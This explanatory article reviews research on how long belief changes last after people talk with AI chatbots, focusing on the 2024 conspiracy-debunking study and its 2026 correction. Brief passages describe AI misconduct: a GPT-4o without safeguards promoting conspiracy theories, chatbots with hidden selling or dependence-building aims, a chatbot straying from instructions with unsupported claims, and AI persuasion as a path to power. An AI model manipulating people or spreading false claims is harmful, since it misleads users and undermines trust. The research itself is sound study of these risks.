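# How long belief change lasts after conversations with AI systems

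## What counts as a lasting change of mind and how it is measured

People who discuss a disputed question with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give a different answer afterwards from the one they gave before. Psychologists and political scientists have documented this in randomised experiments on conspiracy theories, vaccines, climate change, election candidates and moral questions. The conversations often last less than 15 minutes. Many of the published results are based on answers given within minutes of the last message, which don't show how much of the change remains weeks or months later.

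Whether a change of mind lasts matters in practice. A health agency gains little from persuading someone to get vaccinated if the effect fades before the appointment, and a political campaign needs the voters it wins over to stay persuaded until election day. Similarly, people who worry that an AI system could gain power through persuasion have to ask whether it would need the public to stay convinced or only to agree at the right moment.

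An answer given straight after the conversation can't establish a lasting change of mind, because it may have other causes. Someone who moves a slider from 40 to 55 may have changed their mind, or they may be agreeing out of courtesy after ten minutes with a patient and well-informed partner. They may have guessed what the researchers hope to find and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. They may also be answering from whatever comes to mind first, as people often do, and for a little while that is whatever the chatbot wrote last. This last effect wears off even if the person never reconsiders the question.

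### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

A belief is what a person takes to be true. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) measured beliefs in conspiracy theories by asking participants how confident they were that a statement was true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). An attitude is a judgement for or against something, such as a policy or a candidate. An intention is a plan. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans how likely they were to vote in the 2024 presidential election. Behaviour is what a person does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave participants a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to Save the Children.

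Any of these four can change without the others. A parent may accept that a vaccine is safe and never book the appointment, or book it to please a doctor while still doubting its safety. So a lasting change in one is weak evidence about the others. A referee raised this issue in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, noting that the researchers had asked people about their preferences again after a month but had not looked at turnout or donations.

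### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments share the design that Hackenburg and colleagues used to study political attitudes. Before the conversation, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on three 0 to 100 items, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a persuader, either an AI or a human, or to an active control, a chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants then answered the same three items again. The immediate effect is the difference between treated and control participants' ratings after the conversation, adjusted for their initial ratings. Researchers report it in percentage points (pp), where one point is a hundredth of the scale. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the team invited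 everyone back for a follow-up survey with the same items.

Conspiracy experiments add a step because participants bring their own theories. In *Just the Facts*, participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why, and a language model condensed their answer into a single statement. Participants rated this statement, the focal belief, before and after a conversation about it.

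A control group helps separate the effect of persuasion from changes that would have happened anyway. Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Some of them will have scored that high partly by chance and would give a lower rating if asked again, even without persuasion, which is known as regression to the mean. In the second of the paper's two studies, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who debated their conspiracy theory with the AI, and by 1.4 points among people who talked with it about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Regression to the mean therefore explains very little of the drop. The control group matters even more over a follow-up of several months, since news and everyday events also change people's answers.

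Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect, as a percentage. Suppose treated and control participants both start at an average of 50. After the conversation, the treated group averages 61 and the control group 51, so the immediate effect is 10 pp. A month later, the averages are 56 and 52. The effect is now 4 pp, so retention is 40% and decay is 60%. Someone who ignored the control group would see that the treated group was 11 pp above its starting average after the conversation and 6 pp above it a month later, and would report 55% retention.

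Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, a retention of 14%. They calculated both numbers from the conversations of people who returned for the follow-up. This is good practice, because otherwise the retention figure would compare two different sets of people.

A retention figure also needs to be reported with the time between the conversation and the follow-up. An earlier paper from the same group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reported retention of 36% and 42% in two chat conditions after one month. Comparing these figures with the 14% doesn't give a rate of decay, because the experiments differed in more than their timing. Even within one experiment, a single follow-up measures how much of the effect remains, but not how it faded. An effect that lost most of its size in the first three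 days and then held steady for a year could produce the same result at one month as an effect that declined evenly.

Retention can also mislead when the immediate effect is small. Keeping 80% of a 2-percentage-point effect leaves 1.6 points, which is less than the 3.6 points left after keeping 30% of a 12-point effect. The absolute effect at follow-up matters at least as much as the percentage retained.

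### Is it a change of mind or an obliging answer?

One way researchers have tried to reduce demand effects is to avoid drawing participants' attention to the persuasive framing. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), participants rated their preferred level of defence spending before and after talking to a chatbot. The researchers explained the study's purpose only at the end, and asked people not to tell other participants.

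The other tactic is to tell participants outright that the AI wants to change their minds. If they are mostly trying to please, this warning should make them move more, because they now know what counts as pleasing. Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by 9.1 points among participants who were warned and by 10.9 points among those who were not, a difference well within chance. Their experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed a modest demand effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. Neither result suggests that participants were mostly trying to please, but a warning can also put people on their guard, and that resistance could hide a small increase in their willingness to please.

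The follow-up also helps test whether participants meant their answers. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted, and Costello and colleagues make the same point about an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs with a two-month follow-up. This seems right as far as it goes, since a person who gave a polite answer in November has little reason to remember or repeat it the following September.

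But the argument applies only to the part of the effect that survives. When an effect drops from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, the remaining 1.9 points probably reflect a real change of opinion. The loss of the other 11 points could mean that people changed their minds and then changed back, or that fewer of them changed their minds than the first survey suggested. A follow-up cannot distinguish these two explanations for low retention.

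### Two ways of estimating persistence

Two common ways to calculate how much of an effect remains can give very different results from the same data.

The assignment comparison is the simpler one. At follow-up, researchers compare everyone they assigned to treatment with everyone they assigned to control. Because assignment was random, a later difference between the groups comes from the conversation, chance, or uneven dropout. The comparison includes indirect effects of the conversation, such as when it prompted someone to read articles the next day and the articles changed their mind. It also includes any "sleeper effect", which is absent at first and appears later.

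The persistence coefficient starts from individuals. Call a person's rating before the conversation t0, the rating right after it t1 and the rating at follow-up t2. Lin and colleagues fit this regression:

(t2 − t0) = b0 + b1 × (t1 − t0) + b2 × t0

The key number is b1, which is 1 if people keep all of their immediate change and 0 if the later change is unrelated to it. A b1 of 0.34 would mean that someone who moved ten points at first tends to have moved 3.4 points further by follow-up than an otherwise similar person who did not move at first.

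Lin and colleagues prefer this method because it has more statistical power, a claim they support with simulations in the supplement to their paper. They created artificial participants in two groups, with between 500 and 2,000 people per experiment. Each person got a starting attitude and an immediate change. The average change differed between the groups by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations, and individuals varied a good deal around it. At follow-up, each person kept some fraction of their change, averaging from 10% to 90%, plus random noise. The team ran each of the 400 combinations of settings 1,000 times.

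| Estimate | Settings with a statistically significant result, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Immediate effect | 333 (83%) |
| Assignment comparison at follow-up | 163 (41%) |
| Persistence coefficient | 339 (85%) |

The researchers built some persistence into all 400 settings. The assignment comparison failed to detect it in 237, while the persistence coefficient failed to detect it in 61. On average, the coefficient matched the true rate exactly.

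That is strong evidence that the assignment comparison is poor at detecting small remaining effects, but it is a less convincing reason to trust the coefficient. One sign of the problem is that, in the table, the coefficient reached significance slightly more often than the immediate effect did. What remains of a treatment effect should not be easier to detect than the effect itself. It is easier here because the coefficient is calculated without using who received which treatment, so it reflects every difference between individuals, whatever the cause.

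This is harmless in the simulations, where the conversation produces all movement between t0 and t1, but real ratings also contain random error. Consider a case where nobody's opinion changes and each of the three ratings misses the person's true position by a small random amount. Someone whose first rating was too low will tend to score higher on the second and third, so both changes, which are measured from that first rating, will tend to be positive. The two changes are therefore correlated across people, and b1 comes out close to 0.5 even though nobody was persuaded.

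Lin and colleagues include t0 in the regression to guard against statistical artefacts, but this doesn't remove the problem. Suppose nobody's true position changes, true positions have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the slips have a standard deviation of 5. The regression would still estimate persistence at 900 ÷ (2 × 900 + 25), or 0.49. When real change and slips occur together, the slips pull the estimate towards a half, so it is too high if true persistence is below a half and too low if it is above.

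Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational and open to confounding. They argue that only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings, which left hardly any time for an outside event to shift a person's second and third answers but not the first. They also liken the method to the "surrogate index", a technique for estimating long-term effects from short-term proxies. The eight-minute argument addresses outside events well, but it doesn't rule out errors in the first rating or participants who tried to please the researchers in both later ratings.

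An active control group would help because researchers could run the same regression on people who never discussed the subject and see what coefficient appears without that discussion. The American election experiment had no such group, as it compared a pro-Harris AI with a pro-Trump AI. Two of the paper's referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, wrote in the peer review file that the simulation code was more advanced than they were comfortable fully evaluating, and suggested that a statistical expert check it.

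The estimate of how much of an effect lasts depends on the method. For candidate preference, the persistence coefficient was 0.34 after more than a month, while the assignment comparison put the remaining effect at 26% of the original, which was not distinguishable from zero. Vargiu and Nai (2025) were using the coefficient when they wrote, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that roughly a third of the effect had persisted and that this counted against dismissing the first shifts as volatile.

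The gap between the two methods is much wider for the stated intention to vote for Trump. The coefficient of 0.63 appears to show strong persistence, but the assignment comparison found a difference of 0.04 points between the groups, against 2.22 points right after the conversation. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.55 to 2.64, so the data are consistent with both a complete loss of the effect and no loss at all. The assignment comparison is the one that tests causation, and its result here is inconclusive. The coefficient can't settle the question and is best treated as supporting evidence, most useful where the two methods agree.

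### People who do not come back

Every follow-up loses participants. If they leave at random, the estimated effect only becomes less precise. Differential attrition, when dropout differs between treated and control groups, can also bias the estimate. Suppose the chatbot irritated some people, who stayed unpersuaded and ignored the invitation to a second survey. The treated people who returned would then be more persuaded on average than the whole treated group, and the effect would seem to have lasted better than it did. Equal dropout rates are reassuring but don't rule out this bias, since the two groups can lose equal numbers of different sorts of people.

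Researchers' checks on whether dropout has biased their results vary widely in quality. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that 47 of 53 participants returned after about two weeks, and that dropout had no significant association with gender. Two men and four women had left. With only six dropouts, the test had almost no power to detect a difference. It would also have been more important to check whether those six had moved as much as the others right after the conversation.

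A more useful method is to make a near-worst-case assumption about people who drop out. In the second *Just the Facts* study, some participants left between starting the chat and giving their final rating: 5.08% of those in the debunking dialogue, 0.82% of those who received a single message and 2.40% of controls. These losses were small but uneven, so Costello and colleagues gave every missing person a final rating equal to their first, which assumes their belief did not change. The estimated effect of the dialogue fell only slightly, from about 13 points to 12.5.

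Lin and colleagues did the same for the 16.05% of participants who did not return at follow-up, and the persistence coefficient for candidate preference fell from 0.34 to 0.25. The assumption is harsh but not the harshest possible, because it doesn't allow for people who ended up further from the AI's position than they began.

Researchers can also reweight the follow-up sample so that it resembles the original. If young people return less often than older ones, for example, researchers give more weight to each young person who does return. This corrects only for traits that the survey recorded.

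Lee bounds make fewer assumptions about who dropped out. If 95 of 100 treated people return and 90 of 100 controls do, the treated group includes about five extra returners who would have dropped out as controls. Nobody knows which five, so researchers calculate the effect twice, once without the five most persuaded treated returners and once without the five least persuaded. The true effect for people who would have returned in either group lies between the two results, allowing for sampling error, provided that assignment to treatment never makes anyone less likely to return. The bounds widen quickly as the gap in return rates grows.

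Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of the original 4,055 people (69%) in their attitude experiments. Return rates did not differ between those who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human. The AI's lead over human persuaders remained after they applied both reweighting and bounding.

### When a follow-up finds nothing

A follow-up that finds no significant effect does not show that the effect is gone, because the sample may have been too small to detect a weaker one. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so detecting an effect that has shrunk to 40% of its original size takes about six times as many people (1 ÷ 0.4², or 6.25), yet follow-ups have fewer people than the original study.

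In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders had an immediate effect of 7.3 pp. Months later the effect was 0.4 pp, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 1.9, and the researchers describe it as no longer detectable. Most of the effect has clearly gone, but the upper end of the interval is about a quarter of the original effect, which is a larger share than the 14% the AI is estimated to have retained. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to show that the AI's effect lasted better than the human persuaders' as a share of the initial effect. The researchers claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share.

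It is just as easy to mistake a failure to detect fading for proof that nothing faded. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports on an AI dialogue meant to make people more willing to admit they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 scale points right after the dialogue and 0.187 two weeks later, with a reported retention ratio of 1.02 and "no detectable attenuation". The paper tests the change between the two dates directly, which many do not. The interval around that change runs from −0.092 to 0.091, so the study could have missed a loss of 0.09, nearly half the effect. The best guess is still that little or nothing faded in two weeks.

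Studies often have no follow-up survey, so they cannot show whether a change of mind lasted. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people seek everyday advice from a chatbot, on matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as selling something or encouraging dependence on AI. Participants rated a related belief before and after five to ten exchanges. The researchers took some care over the second rating, using distractor questions at the start of the study and open-ended questions about what had influenced people, but they did not measure the belief again later. The paper names this as a limitation, because without a later survey they could not tell "durable attitude revision" from "transient compliance".

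## The 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs and its correction

The best-known experiment with a follow-up survey is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. It appeared in *Science* and won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science gives to the most outstanding paper of the year, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The paper reports that a conversation of about eight minutes cut belief in a conspiracy theory by a fifth, and that belief was just as low two months later. A result with almost no decay deserves a close look, both because the political experiments described above kept between 14% and 42% of their effects and because the team found errors in its data in 2026, which it has since corrected.

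### How the experiment worked

The team recruited Americans through CloudResearch Connect, an online panel of paid survey takers, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. The team used a language model to screen out anyone whose short writing sample was incoherent.

Study 1 ran over four days in January 2024. Participants first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, including a faked moon landing and a royal plot to kill Princess Diana. They then described a theory of their own and the evidence or events that had first convinced them of it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized the theory, and this summary became the focal belief. The analysis included only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory, accepted the summary as accurate and rated it at 50 or above. The average starting rating was about 84.

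Software assigned 60% of participants to a conversation about their theory and 40% to an active control. For the first group, the model received the person's theory, rating and reasons before it wrote anything, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to stop believing. Its first message could therefore answer the evidence that this particular person found convincing. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts at debunking had failed because they rebutted a generic version of a theory, when two believers in the same plot may have quite different reasons for it. (In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues later varied features of the conversation to find out what makes it work.)

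The conversation had three rounds, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. People in the control group also had three rounds with the same model, but they discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

Belief in the focal theory fell by 21.4% in the treated group and by 1.0% in the control group. The immediate effect was 16.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.8 to 19.7. The often-quoted figure of 20% is a share of people's starting belief, not 20 points on the scale. The average treated participant went from about 84 to about 66, which is still on the believing side. Most people became less sure of their theory without giving it up, though about 27% of treated participants ended below 50, against 2.4% of controls.

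Study 2 followed in February and March 2024 with a larger sample. The team dropped the opening list of 15 theories, which might have suggested ideas to participants, and disabled pasting so participants could not easily have a chatbot write their answers. The effect was smaller, at 12.3 percentage points (10.1 to 14.7).

Invented evidence might have persuaded people just as well, so the team hired a professional fact-checker to review 128 of the AI's claims from a sample of the conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

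### Ten days and two months later

The team recontacted only the participants in Study 1, so it is unknown whether the smaller effect in Study 2 also lasted. The two-month follow-up included 529 people, about a quarter of the 2,190 believers mentioned in the paper's abstract just before the claim that the effect lasted.

| | 10 days | Two months |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who returned | 631 | 529 |
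| Dropout among treated participants | 15.7% | 32.1% |
| Dropout among controls | 15.6% | 31.1% |
| Change in treated participants' belief since the end of the conversation, in points | −0.63 (−2.72 to 1.46) | 0.03 (−2.24 to 2.31) |

The manuscript gives the 10-day change as plus 0.63, but the interval beside it is centred on minus 0.63, so a minus sign is probably missing. A change of that size is negligible in either direction.

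The largest loss in the two-month interval, 2.3 points, would be about 14% of the immediate effect. If the control group's ratings did not change, participants therefore retained at least 86% of the effect at two months, and the best estimate is close to 100%.

The condition about the control group matters because the figures in the table compare treated participants only with their own earlier ratings. According to the paper's supplement, the team also compared the two groups at each date, which would reveal any change in the control group's ratings.

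Dropout is the larger worry. The two groups lost people at nearly the same rate, and the treated participants who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed, but neither check shows whether those who left had been persuaded as much. When Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up (14% of participants, by their count) had returned fully to their original belief, the effect was 12.7 pp (9.5 to 15.9).

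That 14% is close to the dropout rate at 10 days, but nearly a third of the sample was missing at two months. A rough version of the same test for two months assumes that the 68% who returned kept the full 16.8-point effect and the rest kept none. Even on this harsh assumption, the average effect would be about 11.4 points, or 68% of the full effect.

### Committed believers

The paper also reports how well the conversations worked on people with a lot invested in their theory. Among participants who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their understanding of the world, the effect was 5.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), less than half the average in either study. Among the tenth of participants with the most conspiratorial outlook overall, who endorsed nearly all of the 15 listed theories, it was 9.1 points (2.7 to 15.4). The conversations also reduced belief in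 politically charged theories, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 American presidential election and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19.

A further analysis used a machine-learning method to estimate the effect for people with different combinations of traits. Every estimate was a reduction, ranging from about 7 to 21 points. People who trusted AI and institutions more tended to show larger reductions.

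The conversations seem to have worked on committed believers, but less well. The paper concludes that the decrease lasted even for people with deeply entrenched beliefs. However, its results for committed believers come from ratings given right after the conversation, while its persistence result is an average over everyone who returned. The most committed people may have slid back toward their original beliefs while others offset them in the average. The sample also consists of people who take surveys for money, and the paper notes that those who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups might respond differently.

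### Other theories and intended actions

Participants in Study 1 rated the 15 listed theories before and after the conversation, so the team could test whether doubt about one theory spread to others. They excluded any listed theory that matched the one discussed. Average belief in the rest fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the treated group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level (1.5 to 3.4).

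An average over all the theories understates the effect, because people cannot lose much belief in a theory they already reject. The team therefore repeated the analysis with only the theories each person had rated above 50 at the start. Belief in these fell by 9.4 points among treated participants and 3.3 points among controls, whose drop is probably regression to the mean. The difference between the groups was 6.1 points right after the conversation and 5.3 points (2.3 to 8.4) two months later.

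This compares the groups as assigned, and if they started at the same level, retention was about 88%. The interval is wide, from about 38% to complete retention. The result is slightly surprising because the AI had not argued against any of these theories. Someone who had only memorised a few facts about the Kennedy assassination would have no reason, two months later, to doubt that aliens landed at Roswell.

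There is much less evidence about what people did. Study 2, which had no follow-up, asked participants about their intentions minutes after the conversation. The conversation increased their intentions to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory by 0.39 standard deviations, and their willingness to ignore or argue with people who believe it by 0.42 standard deviations. Intentions to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and few people had planned to protest in the first place.

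In the second wave of Study 2, the team tried to measure action by asking participants whether they wanted to sign a petition that GPT-4 Turbo had written to oppose their theory. Many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. For example, a participant who believed that the government was hiding aliens got a petition calling for more government transparency about aliens. When other survey takers judged 404 of the petitions, a majority of raters saw opposition to the theory in only 49% of them, and the researchers dropped the measure.

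### What was wrong with the data

In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while the journal examines it (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). People had told the authors about inconsistencies in the paper and problems with the public dataset that made some of the published values hard to reproduce. The authors investigated and found that the screening rules described in the paper differed from those applied in the analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The notice does not specify whether the extra rows also affected the published estimates.

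Some of the inconsistencies are visible in the accepted manuscript. For Study 1, it starts with 1,190 people and lists exclusions that would leave 753, but it gives the analysed sample as 774. Adding the 1,553 people it gives for Study 2 to those 774 makes 2,327, but the abstract refers to 2,190 believers. These discrepancies do not show that the main result is wrong, but they meant that readers could not tell exactly whose answers the result was based on.

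The authors had reported the problems to the journal the month before, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. They also supplied a corrected analysis and said its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that no finding or conclusion would change.

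On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the study's public data archive. It contains what they call the final corrected tables, and its documentation includes a revised abstract.

| | 2024 manuscript | September 2026 archive |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 sample | 774 | 748 |
| Study 2 sample | 1,553 | 1,346 |
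| Believers, according to the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 with complete ratings |
| Immediate fall in belief, according to the abstract | About 20% | About 20% |
| Two months later, according to the abstract | Effect remained | Effect remained |
| Change from the end of the conversation to 10 days | −0.63 (−2.72 to 1.46) | No new figure in the documentation |
| Change from the end of the conversation to two months | 0.03 (−2.24 to 2.31) | No new figure in the documentation |

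The correction changed who counts as a participant, which reduced the sample by 3% in Study 1 and 13% in Study 2. These are net changes, so the team may have removed more records than the percentages suggest and added others. The archive includes one table that tracks repeated attempts by the same participants and another that marks test records. Researchers need to exclude both kinds of record from an analysis.

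A smaller discrepancy also concerns the standard errors. The 2024 manuscript says that the main estimates used robust standard errors, which allow for answers being more scattered in one group than in another. The archive's documentation says that the correction follows the original code, with ordinary model-based standard errors, which do not allow for this. The choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimates, and with effects this large it is unlikely to change the conclusion.

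The only detail about persistence in the documentation is that the corrected analysis keeps the original restrictions on which follow-up answers to include. The claim of a lasting effect is still in the revised abstract, but the precise figures for the two follow-ups are those from 2024, so it would be sensible to treat the decimals as provisional. Anyone can recalculate them from participants' ratings at 10 days and two months, which are in the new archive. Costello and colleagues have put the code, an itemised list of corrections and a replacement supplement in a separate public archive.

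Rapid decay in the corrected data would be surprising, since Study 1 changed so little in size. But the correction doesn't address the third of participants who were missing at two months or the lack of any follow-up in Study 2. New experiments can help fill those gaps and can also provide an independent check, which is useful because the authors carried out the reanalysis themselves. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments.

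### What visitors to the public website did

In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025), another outsider, examines the method using data from debunkbot.com, a website the researchers had opened where anyone could argue with the AI about a theory of their choice. Costello gave Dollman access to the results. Dollman calls the paper a replication in its subtitle, but it neither reanalyzes the 2024 data nor repeats the experiment. More than 30,000 people had visited the site by January 2025, though most left before the end, and about a third of those who finished withheld their data.

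After the conversation, 61% of these visitors were less certain of their theory, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. There was no control group, so some of the change in both directions is probably noise. There was also no follow-up. The visitors were an unusual group for a conspiracy website, since 68% leaned Democratic and more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Some presumably came to test or tease the bot. Six per cent of visitors rated their theory at 0 both before and after, so about a quarter of those who had not changed did not believe their theory to begin with.

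Dollman included people who started below 50, and objects to using 50 as the line between believers and everyone else. A fall from 40 to 20 halves someone's belief just as a fall from 80 to 40 does, and a person who thinks there is a 40% chance that the earth is flat is badly mistaken even if they don't count as a believer. This is a fair point about whom the 2024 results describe, but it doesn't undermine the measured effect, since the same cutoff applied to treated participants and controls.

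Dollman's own conversation, on a version of the site for people who disagree with experts, was more troubling. Dollman claimed that ketogenic diets may have health benefits beyond cutting calories, but put the chance of this at only 55%. The bot argued as if Dollman were certain of something absurd. Its instructions were to lower the user's belief, with no allowance for beliefs that were reasonable to begin with.

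The 2024 experiment can't show how often conversations with the AI lead people away from the truth. About 1% of participants in Study 2 named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to controls, but the group was so small that the uncertainty interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

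## Later tests on conspiracy beliefs

At least seven later papers repeat the 2024 experiment and report that belief fell by the end of the conversation, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Only one of them includes a follow-up in which researchers asked the same people about the same belief, to see whether it was still lower weeks later. Another paper describes two experiments with follow-up surveys, but the questions were about new events.

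Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran the original experiment, co-wrote at least five of the seven papers, including both papers with follow-ups. The independent evidence is therefore mostly about the immediate effect.

### Repetitions of the immediate effect

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues repeated the effect with GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.2. Their second study was also more encouraging about committed believers than the 2024 paper. The effect was 9.8 points among people who called their theory very important to their understanding of the world and 14.7 points among everyone else, but it did not vary significantly with importance.

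Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. A second conversation then corrected the AI's false claims, and belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction protected participants, but it prevented the experiment from measuring how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

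Nyhan's two Dartmouth experiments could be a valuable independent check, but the public account in Retraction Watch includes no sample sizes, no effect sizes and no mention of a follow-up. For now, they are evidence only for the immediate effect.

*Dialogues on Democracy* reports on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Tailored AI conversations reduced their confidence in those claims more than a control conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland study, found that most people finished with the views they had started with. This does not necessarily contradict the first result, because average belief can fall even when most people don't change their minds. The Maryland chatbot also departed from its instructions and made unsupported claims,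 so participants did not all receive the same treatment.

### Whether it matters that people think the AI is human

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, though all were talking to GPT-4o. Of the 955 people in the final sample, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and the rest discussed another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Whether participants were told they were talking to an AI or an expert made no significant difference.

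The labels may have been too similar for a strong test, because the researchers never said outright that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell.

A Dutch and German team that included none of the original authors got a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people in the United States and Britain who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. They told one group that it was chatting with a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversation lowered belief by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were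 talking to a person.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is talking when the subject is their health, and may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group. By a rough calculation, if those 87 had not changed their minds, the effect of talking to a supposed human would drop to about 9 points and most of the gap would disappear.

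In both experiments, belief fell even when people knew they were talking to a machine. Neither team contacted participants again, so it is unknown whether the drop lasts longer when people think they are talking to a human.

### A chatbot that asks questions

Street epistemology is a style of conversation in which one person asks another how they came to a belief and how reliable their reasons are, without arguing against the belief. For *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked this way. It asked people for their reasons and then for their doubts, and it offered no facts. The study had 2,036 participants across all conditions, and none of the original authors worked on it.

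Belief fell significantly among people who used the chatbot, but it also fell among people who wrote down their doubts and among people who wrote down their reasons for believing. The differences between these groups could have been due to chance, so the chatbot had no clear advantage over writing alone.

The study also had no untreated group. The researchers chose a theory that each person had rated 6 or above on a scale from 0 to 10, so regression to the mean could have lowered the second ratings even if reflection had no effect. Another group reflected on harmless claims about food, such as the health benefits of spicy meals, and became less sure of those too. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection can weaken beliefs of any kind, but regression to the mean would produce much the same result.

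The third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies showed no significant change. The researchers asked for the second rating immediately after the task, so the study did not measure whether any change lasted.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories after five to six weeks

Among the later studies, only *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, measured the same belief again. The report is on the website of the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In January 2025, the team recruited 1,224 American adults who rated at least one of six antisemitic theories above 50 out of 100. Participants explained their belief in their own words. Some then discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others talked with the same model about working from home.

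A third group had the conversation about working from home and then read a message warning that their belief was a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message made the researchers' view obvious but contained no counterevidence. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the message did, and by 13.1 points (10.5 to 15.7) more than the control chat. If participants were mainly trying to please the researchers, the message should have worked nearly as well as the debunking conversation.

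After 35 to 44 days, 896 people (73%) returned for the follow-up, and return rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Rabb and colleagues report that 49% of the effect remained, based on the persistence coefficient.

The group averages look more durable. Among people who had the debunking conversation, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 after it and was 70.3 at follow-up, so 80% of the initial drop remained. Rabb and colleagues attribute most of the decay to the control group, whose ratings declined over the month, narrowing the gap between the groups.

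The 2024 experiment's figure of almost 100% also came from treated participants' own ratings. On that measure, the other study found 80%, so the difference between the two is much smaller than when 49% is compared with almost 100%.

The 49% figure is less certain than its narrow interval (45% to 53%) implies, because a larger sample narrows the interval without removing the coefficient's bias towards a half. The assignment comparison, which Rabb and colleagues ran as an additional check, is better evidence that some effect lasted. It also showed a significant effect on conspiracy beliefs at follow-up.

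The evidence on prejudice is weaker. The conversation did not change participants' average opinion of Jews, but it improved the opinion of the 266 who started out unfavourable by 7.3 points relative to the control chat. The persistence coefficient for this change was 0.53, but the assignment comparison showed no significant effect at follow-up, perhaps because the group was small.

### Theories about an event in the news

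Debunkers have had decades or centuries to collect evidence against most of the theories in these experiments. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method works when a theory is only days old and few facts are available. They ran one experiment after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025.

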